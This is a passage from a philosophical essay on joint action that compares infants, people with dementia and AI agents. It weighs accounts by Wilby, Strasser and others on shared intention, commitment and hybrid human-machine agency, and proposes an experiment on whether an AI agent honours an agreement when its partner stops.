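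Wilby concedes that this is partly an illusion, and that there is "no genuine shared intention" between a caregiver and an infant. Pacherie weakens shared intention until young children can have it, while Wilby keeps it demanding and lets them act jointly without it. If he is right, the father and daughter aren't a counterexample to the requirement, because it applies to shared *intention* and they can act jointly without one. Evidence of toddlers cooperating with no adult nearby would favour Pacherie, because nobody would be keeping the plan in mind for them. The experiments with interrupted activities can't settle the matter, because each child's partner was an adult or a puppet.

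### From children to machines

Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, argue that some artificial systems can take part in joint action too. Their argument, from 2023, runs roughly like this:

1. There are two popular reasons for thinking that machines could never take part: that agency requires a rich network of beliefs and concepts, or that it requires a living body with feelings.
2. It doesn't require the network. Infants and some animals seem to act jointly without one, and a sharp line would mean that children leap from having no intentions to having a full set.
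3. It doesn't require a living body. The way living things meet the conditions for agency may be only one way to meet them.
4. So we should assume by default that some artificial systems can take part.
5. Some systems act with a degree of autonomy, learn from experience and respond to social cues, so people don't merely use them as tools.
6. Partners in a joint action needn't have the same abilities.
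7. Some interactions between humans and machines are therefore minimal joint actions, in which the machine is the lesser partner.

The fourth step is the weakest, because refuting two arguments for excluding machines from joint action doesn't give a reason to include them. Strasser and Wilby also raise another argument for exclusion themselves. On Bratman's account, both partners have to intend the end, so a cook who helps with the hollandaise at gunpoint isn't really collaborating. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing system can intend an end, since a designer or user always supplies the goal. They propose adopting an "AI-stance", in which we treat the machine as fully rational about means but as having nothing to contribute about ends.

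"Nothing" now seems too strong. A model that refuses to translate instructions for making explosives is in some sense assessing an end, even if its developers trained it to do so. But the contrast still fits version B of the grant report fairly well, since the researcher wants the grant and the agent is writing a budget because she asked for one.

An account of joint action can be undemanding enough for young children and still too demanding for machines. Strasser and Wilby observe that people doubt infants can act jointly because infants supposedly can't recognise other minds, and doubt machines can because machines supposedly have no minds of their own. They reject both doubts as grounds for exclusion. However, the less demanding accounts mostly drop the requirement to reason about other minds, which young children do badly and language models do rather well, judging by their test scores.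 These accounts still require participants to want the activity to go on and to care whether their partner stays. Toddlers plainly do the first and seem to do the second, but nobody has shown that a language model does either.

Children also grow into full partners. This matters on Wilby's account because, by pretending that the plan is equally his daughter's, the father helps to make that true later. The researcher's corrections may not outlast the instance she is talking to. They might help developers train a later model, but that model would not be the instance she corrected.

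Still, an agent doesn't have to be developing into a full partner to act with others. A man with advancing dementia can fold sheets with his daughter, and nobody would deny that they are doing it together just because he will be worse next year. Whether they are acting together depends on what he brings to the task now, such as his interest in getting the corners to meet and his waiting for her to take the other end. The same goes for an AI agent, which has to bring something of this kind now.

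### When only one partner is committed

In *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, Strasser (2024) says that minimal joint action requires minimal agency, some way of anticipating what the other will do next, an exchange of social information, and a minimal sense of commitment. She takes this last idea from John Michael and colleagues, who separate the expectations in a commitment from the motivation and treat either one as enough. In the most minimal case, only the human has any sense of commitment.

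This raises the question of what "together" still means. A child at a dolls' tea party may feel committed to her guests, and the passer-by who pushed the "stalled" car may have felt committed to its driver, but neither had a partner. An AI agent, unlike a doll or a man stretching his calves, adjusts to the other party, which is a good reason not to class it with the dolls. It offers to cut the budget when the researcher needs a page, and she plans her pages around its reply. But they don't share an intention if only the researcher has one about what they do together. At most, they act jointly and only she does so on purpose. Strasser places such cases on a scale that runs from mere tool use, through our dealings with machines, animals and infants, to what adults do with each other.

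A more detailed taxonomy first divides human-machine interactions by whether human and machine have a common goal, and whether people have foreseen everything the machine might do. In *coordination*, each pursues its own goal while taking account of the other, as when a robot vacuum cleaner keeps its distance from someone's feet. In *collaboration*, they have a common goal, which the human has set, and programmers have anticipated all of the machine's behaviour. In *cooperation*, the human also sets the common goal, but the machine can do things that nobody anticipated. For example, a solar-powered rover on an unknown planet might keep taking winding routes through the shade, baffling scientists until they discover energy fields that make these routes more energy-efficient.

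In the fourth category, *social partnership*, each partner must be something that the other can treat as an end in itself and not only as a means. This supposedly requires both to be conscious.

The agent in version B would count as cooperating, since nobody foresaw its offer about the travel costs. But cooperation is no closer to partnership than collaboration is. The rover's unpredictability lets it discover things, which makes it more useful but no more committed. A colleague who does exactly what he said he would is a better partner because he is predictable. The fourth category is more helpful for the comparison with children, because it separates a toddler from a machine. A toddler matters for her own sake, however little she understands about intentions. On this view, whether an AI system could ever matter in that way is a question about consciousness, so watching how well it works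 with people won't answer it.

### Pilots, altimeters and navigation apps

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) treats human and machine together as a single agent, which avoids the question of the machine's state of mind. They count as one agent if they serve the same goals, contribute different abilities and keep adjusting to each other reliably over time. For example, a radiologist who looks for tumours with an AI system learns to interpret its confidence levels and typical errors, and her feedback improves its results. On this account, asking first whether the machine is conscious is a category mistake, because the agency belongs to the whole system.

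Even if that's right, the researcher, like the student in the space race, could belong to a larger agent with a goal and still have nobody to share an intention with. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* also follows Gilbert in holding that norms could bind such a pair only through something like a joint commitment, not through rules that humans impose. Yet it leaves the human in control of the goals, so it's hard to see where the machine's side of the commitment would come from.

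Critics worry about "cognitive bloat". If contributing to a result were enough, a scholar who looked things up in Wikipedia would extend her mind to its servers. Defenders reply that a part counts only if it is deeply built into the system and indispensable to how the system processes information. This may exclude Wikipedia, but it's a poor test of partnership. It would count an altimeter as the partner of a pilot who can't do without it in thick cloud, and exclude the researcher's colleague because she could replace that colleague with somebody else from finance.

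Most of these accounts easily exclude a thermostat, which doesn't anticipate anyone or respond to social cues. A navigation app is harder to exclude. The driver chooses the destination, and the app is much better than she is at finding the way. It keeps track of what she does, works out a new route when she misses a turn, and may learn from traffic data. In an unfamiliar city she can hardly manage without it, and she may feel slightly guilty about ignoring it. The main feature it lacks from Strasser and Wilby's description is a response to social cues, and a voice that softened when she sounded cross might supply that. Defenders of a scale can reply that they don't need a sharp line, and that the app is closer to the tools. That's reasonable, but then we learn rather little about a system from hearing that it takes part in minimal joint action.

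The experiments with children suggest a better way to separate the cases. When the driver leaves the route, the app tells her to turn round, so in a sense it does what the toddlers did when their partner stopped. But unlike the three-year-olds, it responds the same way whether or not anyone has agreed to anything.

Researchers could run a similar comparison with AI agents. In one condition, a person agrees with an agent to write a report together. In the other, she starts adding pages, uninvited, to a report that the agent is already writing. In both conditions, she stops halfway. If the agreement matters to the agent, it should be more likely in the first condition to wait for her or ask what has happened, without being told to. The agent would have to keep running while she is silent, since an assistant that runs only when a message arrives can't respond when its partner stops writing.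 The researchers could then reverse the roles, as Gräfenhain and colleagues did, by giving the agent a more urgent task and seeing whether it tells her that it's leaving.
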